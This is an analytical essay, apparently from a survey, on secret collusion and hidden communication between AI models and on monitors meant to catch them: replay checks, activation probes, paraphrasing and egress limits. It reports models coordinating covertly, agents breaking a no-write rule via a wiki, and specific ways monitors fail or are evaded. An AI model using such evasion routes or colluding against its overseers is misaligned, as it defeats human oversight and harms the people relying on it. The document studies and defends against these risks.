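Training can reward secret collusion even if nobody intends it. Suppose a trading model is rewarded for profit and penalized for any collusion that a monitor detects. If sharing information raises profits, hidden collusion earns more reward than either honest trading or open collusion. Motwani and colleagues stress that a badly specified objective is enough to create this incentive. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) found that such rewards can produce hidden communication during training, and that standard countermeasures don't fully prevent it.

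### The strategic confinement argument

Lampson's customer, who couldn't close every leak, could at least limit how much got out. Schroeder de Witt argues that this limit loses much of its value when capable models are at both ends of the channel:

1. Some channel always stays open in a useful system. Nobody can fully specify what a trained model should output, so nobody can find and close every channel.
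2. Some harm turns on a single fact, such as whether a borrower is about to default or whether a person has a particular diagnosis.
3. The sender and receiver can both tell, without discussing it, which fact matters most and how to signal it.
4. The channel therefore has to carry only the answer, which for a yes/no question takes one bit.
5. A low limit on leaked bits therefore doesn't guarantee a low limit on harm.

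The third premise does not hold for an ordinary billing program, because nothing in it would select a credit score to leak over any other part of the file. But two models that can reason about how lending and share prices work could both identify a coming default as the fact to send.

Game theorists have known since Robert Aumann's work in 1974 that a small signal can steer players towards one of many possible joint plans. Schroeder de Witt applies this idea to limits on leaks. He accepts the objection that shared knowledge is just a codebook agreed in advance, which the usual limits already allow for, but replies that the danger comes from the sender's freedom to choose the most harmful thing to send.

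The second premise is plausible for many kinds of collusion. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* assumes that colluding agents typically need to pass only one to three bits per round. Three bits are enough to name the winner of an auction with eight bidders.

### One fact compared with a whole file

Suppose the company is equally likely to default or survive, and the trading model gains $10 million if it bets correctly and loses $10 million if it doesn't. One reliable bit about which will happen raises the model's expected gain from zero to $10 million.

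Leaking a whole file of a million customer records, with 100 bits each, would also do $10 million of harm. But here the harm grows in proportion to the share of the file leaked, so each bit does ten cents of harm.

| Limit on the leak | Harm from the yes/no fact | Harm from the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | $10 million | $0.10 |
| 204 bits | $10 million | $20 |
| 1 million bits | $10 million | $100,000 |
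| 100 million bits | $10 million | $10 million |

The second row shows how much a radio sender could hide in a million noisy symbols with a budget of 0.02 nats. The third shows how much a sender could hide in a million tokens with one bit of entropy each. Both limits protect the file well, but not the yes/no fact.

The file is this safe only if every record is about equally sensitive. If one famous customer's record accounted for half the harm, a sender could identify it with 20 bits and copy it with another 100. A leak of 120 bits would then do $5 million of harm.

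### What a limit on bits does guarantee

A limit on bits does restrict how much a message can improve the receiver's prospects. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) measures a leak by the ratio between what someone can expect to gain after seeing a message and before. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes a result known as the "miracle" theorem, which limits this ratio whatever the gain consists of. If p(y|x) is the probability of message y when the secret is x, the ratio is at most

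Σ_y max_x p(y|x).

This sum is 2 for one bit that arrives without errors. Such a bit can double a thief's chance of guessing a four-digit PIN on the first try, but only from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

The theorem requires gains that are never negative, but the trading model can lose money, so its gains have to be measured from its worst outcome, a loss of $10 million. The bit then exactly doubles its expected gain, from $10 million to $20 million. A single bit is therefore most dangerous when the secret has only a few possible values, such as whether there will be a default, rather than many, such as a PIN.

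### Three ways to restore the link

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions. If any one of them holds, a limit on leaked bits supports a conclusion about harm:

- The sender isn't strategic, so it doesn't pick out the most harmful fact.
- The two parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out a harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact.

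The first condition makes a large difference. If the news of the default were one bit in a file of 100 million bits and a program leaked a random bit from that file, the expected harm would be ten cents.

The third condition is weaker than it looks. The default has an entropy of one bit, so a channel that can carry half a bit in total satisfies the condition. But a receiver with half a bit of information can predict the default correctly 89 percent of the time, which is worth $7.8 million. To reduce the expected gain to $1 million, the overseer would have to cut the total capacity to 0.007 bits. Schroeder de Witt also writes that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which is the safer standard. The third condition is harder to meet for rare facts, because a fact true of only one person in a thousand has an entropy of 0.011 bits.

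### If the parties never settled a convention

A receiver can't use a hidden bit unless it knows where to look for it. Motwani and colleagues asked models to choose an encoding scheme without consulting each other. Two copies of GPT-4 chose the same scheme about 56 percent of the time when the schemes were simple and 16 percent when they were complex. If the receiver has to guess whenever the choices differ, the bit about the default is worth $5.6 million with a simple scheme and $1.6 million with a complex one.

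Motwani and colleagues told GPT-4 models to pass hidden messages while an overseer watched, and the models succeeded about 26 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that monitoring would probably contain models of that generation, but that the relevant abilities were improving quickly.

Later models are often good at finding Schelling points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments in which people tried to choose the same answer as a partner they couldn't contact. When simply asked to pick an answer, the main group of models agreed more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, they did about as well as people on one set of questions but clearly worse on another, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed more often, and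 longer reasoning didn't help.

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model would find each other without being told to collude. Between 2 and 128 copies took the same four-question quiz, each with notes containing half of the answers. They could all write to a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's page only by guessing its exact title. The instructions forbade sharing answers and didn't mention that the other players were copies.

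The researchers counted how often a copy whose notes lacked an answer gave the correct one after reading it on another copy's page. Averaged over five models, this happened in 17 percent of opportunities with 2 copies and 56 percent with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13 to 93 percent across models. In a wider test with 16 copies, the ban on sharing reduced collusion in 8 of 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55 percent of opportunities without the ban and never colluded with it.

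The game imitates a real incident. OpenAI agents that were supposed to read the internet but not write to it used a public wiki to help each other with their tasks. The wiki held about 17,000 agent edits from May and June 2026.

Nothing on the quiz wiki was hidden, so the experiment supports the premise about shared conventions but not the one about a channel that escapes the monitor. It also weakens Schroeder de Witt's claim that outsiders generally can't predict a trained model's conventions. One model, Qwen3-8B, used the same form of title 51 percent of the time, and an overseer with a copy of that model could easily have discovered this.

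Using different models for different roles makes conventions less reliable. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B chose the same title 64 percent of the time and two copies of Qwen3-8B did so 30 percent of the time, but a Gemma and a Qwen matched 5 percent of the time. Groups that mixed the two models colluded less than the weighted average of single-model groups.

Models may also be able to find partners whose identity they don't know. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) told models to identify an unknown partner in a monitored group. Some models succeeded at rates well above chance, and monitors with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent usually missed most of the successful pairs.

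### If the receiver's actions are limited or watched

A limit on what the receiver can do caps the harm directly. If the trading model can gain or lose no more than $100,000 on the company, a hidden message about the company's default is worth at most $100,000, whether it contains one bit or a million, even if the hidden channel is perfect.

Watching the receiver can also work when its choices can later be checked against the outcomes. Suppose an honest trading model has a 50% chance of getting each bet right, independently of the others. With a total budget of 0.02 nats over 100 bets, a dishonest model can get only about one extra bet right on average, however much inside information it receives.

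Collusion is much harder to detect from a single bet. If the model is certain to be right, one correct bet gives the monitor only 0.69 nats of evidence, and the best possible monitor has a balanced accuracy of 75 percent. By the time the monitor sees that the bet was correct, the company has defaulted and the trading model has made its profit. Schroeder de Witt similarly argues that detecting the effects of hidden messages helps only if the effects are visible in time.

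*Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of agents by comparing their actions with those that would have served their shared goal best. An auditor can do this without decoding any messages. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* predicts that this approach will work less well when the collusion barely changes the outcome.

### If the bit arrives with errors

If the bit is wrong with probability e, the trading model's expected gain is

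$10 million × (1 − 2e).

An error rate of 30 percent reduces the bit's value to $4 million, and at 50 percent the bit is worthless. The sender can restore most of the value by repeating the bit, but this leaves more evidence.

Suppose the trading model can see 10,000 of the bank's loan decisions. An honest screening model approves 30 percent of applicants, in no predictable pattern. To signal a default, the dishonest model raises the probability of approval to 70 percent for k applicants. Both models use a shared key to work out the positions of these applicants. If no default is coming, the dishonest model changes nothing. The trading model checks whether the bank approved most of the k applicants. If it relied on only one of these decisions, it would be wrong 30 percent of the time.

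The monitor doesn't know which of the 10,000 decisions were altered, so the signal is diluted across all of them. As with radio signals, the evidence grows with the square of the number of altered symbols. Here, k altered decisions give the monitor about 0.38k²/10,000 nats of evidence.

| Repetitions (k) | Chance that the receiver is wrong | Expected gain | Evidence in the record (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
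| 1 | 30% | $4.0 million | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 16% | $6.7 million | 0.001 |
| 11 | 8% | $8.4 million | 0.005 |
| 25 | 2% | $9.7 million | 0.024 |

Twenty-five repetitions restore about 97 percent of the bit's value but slightly exceed a budget of 0.02 nats. If the record had 100 decisions, the same budget would allow only two repetitions, which are no better than one because the receiver has to guess whenever the two differ.

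Noise therefore protects the bank best when the record is short. It gives much less protection if the screening model can also lower its approval rate slightly for everyone else, because the model can then match the baseline exactly and repeat the bit without leaving evidence.

### Looking for collusion across agents

When agents belong to different companies, a monitor may see only their messages, timings and actions, and often not all of those. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* shows that if each message adds its own evidence, a monitor that sees only a fraction of the colluders' messages gets at most that fraction of the evidence. For example, if the full record contains 2 nats of evidence, a monitor that sees a quarter of the messages gets about 0.5 nats, and the best possible score falls from 84 to 69 percent. The paper also proposes a detector,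 but the performance figures in its tables are placeholders rather than measurements.

A company that runs all the agents itself can also read their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) told some agents in committee discussions to collude, and trained simple classifiers called *probes* on the agents' activations. They then applied the probes to blackjack games in which colluding agents passed information through ordinary-looking public signals.

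For each of the four models tested, the best way of combining the probes' scores ranked a colluding game as more suspicious than an honest one at least 99 percent of the time. Models that read only the transcripts couldn't tell the games apart without help. Even with some examples of collusion from the committee task, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games. However, no single way of combining the probes' scores was best for every model and task, so an overseer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The probes also transferred only partly to settings where collusion emerged without instructions. In one of these settings, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

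*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that collusion probes mostly detect whether an agent was told to collude, not whether it decided to. In the experiments, committees of three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B talked for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, some members had secret instructions to push the worse option. In another 300, some members had the same instructions plus a note saying they had decided to refuse.

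A probe trained by the published method couldn't tell colluders from refusers. A probe whose training data included refusers did better, catching 86 percent of collusion attempts before the vote with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It ranked a colluder above a refuser almost every time when the instructions were still in the agents' context, but only 61 percent of the time when the researchers removed the instructions and scored the same messages again.

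Testing a detector after the vote can also inflate its results. At that point, a rule that flags votes for the worse option separates successful collusion from other runs almost perfectly, but before the vote it catches nothing. Reading the discussion helps little, because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the worse option. Even a detector given every member's public position in each round caught only 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

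To isolate the decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices caught 45 percent of attempts at the same false-alarm rate, so activations do contain some information about the decision. The researchers also trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights and gave them no instructions to collude. The probes ranked these agents above honest ones 99.5 percent of the time, though the probes may have detected other traces of the training.

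Mixing different models makes conventions less reliable, but it may also make collusion harder to detect. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tested a monitor that reads activations and actions in simulated auctions. The monitor ranked collusion above honest bidding 99 percent of the time when the bidders were copies of one model, but 85 percent of the time when they were different models. The hidden signals in this test used a fixed code, and models that change their signals over time might be harder to catch.

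## Shrinking the hidden channel

An overseer who can't find hidden messages can still reduce how much information they carry. The overseer can recompute the output on a trusted machine, rewrite the text before the receiver sees it, or limit what leaves the system.

### Recomputing the output

A trusted server that has the same model, prompt and seed as the suspect one can repeat its random draws and check whether each token matches. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly. When a token doesn't match, there are usually only two or three candidates. The mismatches come from rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling. The difference changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied for the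 highest score.

Rinberg and colleagues use this comparison against an intruder who controls the server and hides the model's weights in its replies, while an accomplice outside sends the queries. The defense depends on keeping three things out of the intruder's reach: the trusted server, a log of every prompt, reply and seed, and the random choice of which replies to check. It also fails if the intruder can choose the seed, because the intruder could then restart a reply with new seeds until it contained the right words, and the result would pass every check.

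The trusted server reads the finished reply in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it again, and gets the model's scores for every position. It then applies the random numbers generated from the seed and estimates how likely it is that rounding alone produced each token. It accepts tokens whose estimated likelihood is above a chosen threshold.

An intruder who wants to avoid an alarm can choose only among acceptable tokens. If position i has aᵢ of them, a reply of n tokens can hide at most

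log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + … + log₂ aₙ bits.

A position can carry at most one hidden bit if it has two acceptable tokens, and none if it has only one. If 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the channel can carry at most 0.02 bits per token on average.

An intruder might hide more information by steering the reply towards text with more near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues prove that the limit stays close to 0.02 bits if the receiver doesn't know the seed and the intruder has time to try only a limited number of continuations. They assume that near-ties occur independently, and they don't establish how many an intruder could create with carefully chosen prompts.

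The paper also gives a formula for a server that learns each random number only after committing to the previous token. This should give a tighter limit, but with the same values the result is 0.86 bits per token. The formula seems to assume that every forced token is the opposite of what the sender wanted, which would give the receiver as much information as the right token. If forced tokens are treated as random instead, the limit is about 0.0003 bits per token.

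Rinberg and colleagues used four open models to generate up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what it could send if it chose tokens freely.

The false-alarm rate isn't entirely clear. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or one honest token in 100, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000. The paper's charts use percentages, which suggests the lower figure. Even at that rate, an honest reply of 500 tokens has about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one flagged token, so a company couldn't treat every flag as proof of a break-in.

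### How long a leak would take

For a one-terabyte model on a system that sends out about a terabyte a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the check lengthens the theft from about one day to more than 200. The one-day figure assumes that the intruder can fill replies with arbitrary tokens, which carry about 16 bits each but would look like gibberish. An intruder who has to write normal text even without the check might manage one bit per token, and the check slows that intruder by a factor of about 12.

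The table assumes 500 billion tokens a day, which is a terabyte at 16 bits per token:

| What limits the intruder | Bits per token | Time to leak one terabyte | Tokens needed to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1 day | 16 |
| Text has to look normal | 1 | 16 days | 256 |
| Replay, at 0.5 percent of 16 bits | 0.08 | 200 days | 3,200 |
| Replay, receiver without the seed | 0.02 | 800 days | 12,800 |

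Replay therefore protects the weights much better than it protects a password. Even under the strictest limit in the table, a 256-bit key can leak in about 26 replies of 500 tokens.

The company can check a random sample of replies instead of all its traffic. If 1 percent of replies contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

### Removing the rounding noise

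If the trusted server could reproduce every output exactly, a single mismatch would prove tampering and this channel would close. *Vosti* (2026) defines an inference system as deterministic if the same model, settings, prompt and sampler state always produce scores that are identical to the last bit. The reproducible-output modes of vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs, still do not meet this standard.

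Reproducing a model's output exactly used to slow inference substantially, but newer methods reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) found that the standard method cut the speed of a whole batch of 11 requests by 56 percent, even though only one of them needed reproducible output. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than the standard method, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of its own reproducible computations as minimal.

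Exact matching also requires both servers to do the arithmetic the same way. An overseer may want the trusted server to use different hardware and software so that one break-in can't compromise both, but then the comparison has to allow for some rounding differences.

### Checking after every reply

A patient intruder can use so few odd tokens in each reply that no single reply looks suspicious. The monitor then has to combine evidence across replies, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A monitor that applies a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate to each of 250 honest replies has a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

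Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, avoid this with an *e-process*, a running score that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. As long as the server is honest, the score's expected value is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops. By *Ville's inequality* (1939), the probability that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays at fair odds without borrowing has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long the game lasts.

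Suppose 10 percent of honest replies contain a certain kind of mismatch, and the monitor is testing for a compromised server that produces it in half of its replies. The monitor multiplies the score by 0.5/0.1 = 5 after a reply with the mismatch and by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 after a reply without it. With an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 1. If the server is compromised in this way, the score's logarithm grows by an average of 0.51 nats per reply, which is the relative entropy between the two cases, and the score reaches 200 after roughly ten replies.

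The actual monitor isn't given the attacker's rate, so it estimates the rate from earlier replies and always fixes the factors before the next one arrives. It also uses the gap between the two leading tokens, because rounding rarely changes their order when the gap is wide. It keeps one score for each of seven minimum gaps and raises an alarm when the average of the scores reaches 200.

The honest rates come from 125 replies collected while the server is known to be clean, with an allowance for sampling error. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1 percent, as long as the prompts and software stay similar to those in the clean period.

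Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker on four models. One kind doesn't know the seed, so its mismatches often fall where the gap is wide. It sent 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the monitor caught it in every one of 1,000 resampled sequences of replies, typically after 6 to 14 replies. The other kind knows the seed and hides bits only in near-ties. The table shows how often the monitor caught it within 250 replies at the highest rate tested:

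| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The monitor raised no false alarms on honest replies. It failed on the two models with the most rounding noise, which helps hide the attacker's message. The replies in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test totaled about 70,000 tokens, so the attacker could send about 2,100 bits without triggering an alarm, enough for eight 256-bit keys.

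Watching for longer may not help the monitor detect an attacker. About 75 percent of honest replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B contain at least one mismatch, but after calibrating on 125 replies, the monitor has to allow for a true honest rate as high as about 86 percent. An attacker who keeps the rate below 86 percent produces no usable evidence on this measure. Calibrating on more replies would narrow the gap between the two rates.

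For comparison, the researchers also tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' method puts in its most suspicious class. The rule missed every attacker without the seed and raised a false alarm on every honest sequence in the comparison. These attackers used only tokens the model ranked highly, which the method never puts in that class, whereas honest sampling sometimes picks a low-ranked token. Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine the scores of many tokens, so the result counts against this alarm rule, not their limit on capacity.

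### When the model itself is the sender

Replay detects a server whose output differs from what its model would produce. If the model itself hides messages through its token probabilities, replay misses them, because an identical copy on the trusted server has the same probabilities and produces the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case.

A monitor who knows what an honest model's token probabilities look like can still detect such a model from its token probabilities. In *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, a classifier that read only the text had an AUC of 0.62, while one that saw all the token probabilities had an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance of ranking a text with a hidden message above one without, and guessing scores 0.5.

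A company can also shrink the channel by logging token probabilities for its own monitor and withholding them from customers. In both of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' attacks, the receiver decodes the message using the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services return with each reply. Without them, the attacker would need a slower code that works from the text alone.

### Rewriting the output

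An overseer can also add noise by having another model paraphrase each reply before it goes out. This doesn't require a seed or a trusted copy, and it works whether the sender is an intruder or the model itself. The hidden channel keeps some capacity unless half the received bits are wrong, as with any noisy channel. At an error rate of 45 percent, a sender with a million bits could still get about 7,000 through.

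Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested how well paraphrasing works when a detector decides which replies to paraphrase. They hid messages in replies from two models with about 7 billion parameters. One method hid a bit in every token by choosing among the model's eight most likely options. The other swapped synonyms and hid only one to four bits in a reply. A message counted as blocked if the receiver failed to recover all of it. The results are for 104 replies, each in a clean version and one version per method:

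| | Paraphrase everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages blocked | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages blocked | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Clean replies paraphrased | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Paraphrasing destroyed nearly every synonym message it was applied to, but the cautious detector let almost all synonym messages through unchanged. A better paraphraser would therefore have made no difference. The detector's overall score hid this weakness because it included messages in invisible characters, which a simple scan always finds. Across all messages, the detector ranked a reply with a hidden message as more suspicious than a clean one 90 percent of the time. For synonym messages alone, the figure was 73 percent.

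An attacker can exploit a blind spot like this with existing methods. In a smaller test with 48 replies and the sensitive setting, some attackers switched methods whenever a message failed to get through. Against a paraphraser that always rewrote a given text the same way, they delivered 19 bits per round after the first switch, versus 10 for attackers who never switched. All the successful messages used synonyms. The gain came from only six of the 48 replies and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Randomizing the paraphrases showed no clear benefit.

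A message counted as blocked if even one bit was wrong, so a blocked message could still carry some information. After fixed paraphrasing, 49.6 percent of the bits that the token-choice decoder returned were correct, about what chance would give. After randomized paraphrasing, 54.2 percent were correct. Dimgba and Williams don't treat this as evidence of a leak, because the bits aren't independent. They didn't test senders who repeat a message across many replies to overcome the noise.

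Paraphrasing everything gives the best protection but changes every honest reply. Paraphrased replies scored about 0.96 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals. However, the same small model did the paraphrasing and the scoring, and nobody checked whether facts or computer code had survived. A faithful paraphrase also preserves meaning, so it can't remove a message that the sender hides in the choice of facts or recommendations.

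### Capping and logging what leaves

The most direct way to shrink the channel is to limit how much hidden information can leave. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a checkpoint that every outgoing message from an AI agent has to pass. The checkpoint removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts data fields in a standard order. It can also standardize spacing and word choice, and delay messages so they go out on a fixed schedule.

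The checkpoint also gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits, which refills at a steady rate. Each message uses up as many bits as the checkpoint estimates it could hide. For example, a random-looking string in base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, can hold six bits per character. If the allowance refills at 100 bits an hour, a 50-character string uses up three hours' worth. Once the allowance runs out, the checkpoint delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

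To measure what still gets through, Metere built 15 working encoders and decoders for text, images and sound, and calculated the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits recovered. With every text defense switched on, the text and timing channels carried nothing. With the default settings, the average reduction was 60.2 percent. By default, the checkpoint applies only changes that no reader would notice and logs the rest, so messages hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 got through in full, though the log flagged all of them.

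Stronger settings can slow responses or degrade the output. Rounding message send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Sending messages on a fixed schedule closed the channel but makes users wait. Some channels can't be closed without ruining the output. For example, an agent that sends images can signal through their overall brightness. Forcing each image to one of eight brightness levels limits this signal to three bits per image, but removing the signal entirely would make a dark chart and a bright one look the same.

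These measurements come from Metere's own product and give only a lower bound on the true capacity. Capacity is the most information that any encoder and decoder could get through, but a test can only find the best of those it tries. The difference can be large. Metere's image defense erases the two lowest binary digits of each color value, so encoders that use those digits have a measured capacity of zero. Metere acknowledges that data hidden in the third-lowest digit gets through intact. In a test image of 128 by 128 pixels, using that digit in just one color can hide more than 16,000 bits.

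Rinberg and colleagues' limit counts every token that the check would accept, so it is an upper bound that also covers encoders nobody has thought of. But it applies only to the choice of tokens, and only if their assumptions about the seed, the log and the trusted server hold.

### Which channels remain open

Which measures help an overseer depends on whether the threat is an intruder on the server or the model itself:

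| Where the message is | Replay with a fixed seed | Paraphrasing | Limits on what leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder's choice of tokens | Leaves a few hundredths of a bit per token | Disrupts most known codes | Cap the total |
| Wording chosen by the model | No effect if the copy has the same weights | Disrupts most known codes | Cap the total |
| The decision or facts in a reply | Catches an intruder's changes but not the model's | No effect | Cap the number of options |
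| Timing of messages | No effect | No effect | Close it with a fixed schedule |
| Backups and developers' accounts | No effect | No effect | Work only if traffic passes the same checkpoint |

Replay is therefore the weakest of the three methods against a model that the overseer doesn't trust, although it gives the strongest guarantee against an intruder. Paraphrasing and limits on output still work against an untrusted model, but they don't change its decisions.

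Suppose the bank's screening model writes a 100-token note about each applicant, which might hide 100 bits. The bank could replace the note with a form that contains only the decision and one of eight reasons, which can hide at most four bits. Over 10,000 applications, the forms could still hide up to 40,000 bits, and a single bit is enough to warn an accomplice that a large borrower is about to default. To close this channel too, the bank would have to determine the decisions and reasons itself, as Lampson's customer did by calculating the bill, and it would then no longer need the model.
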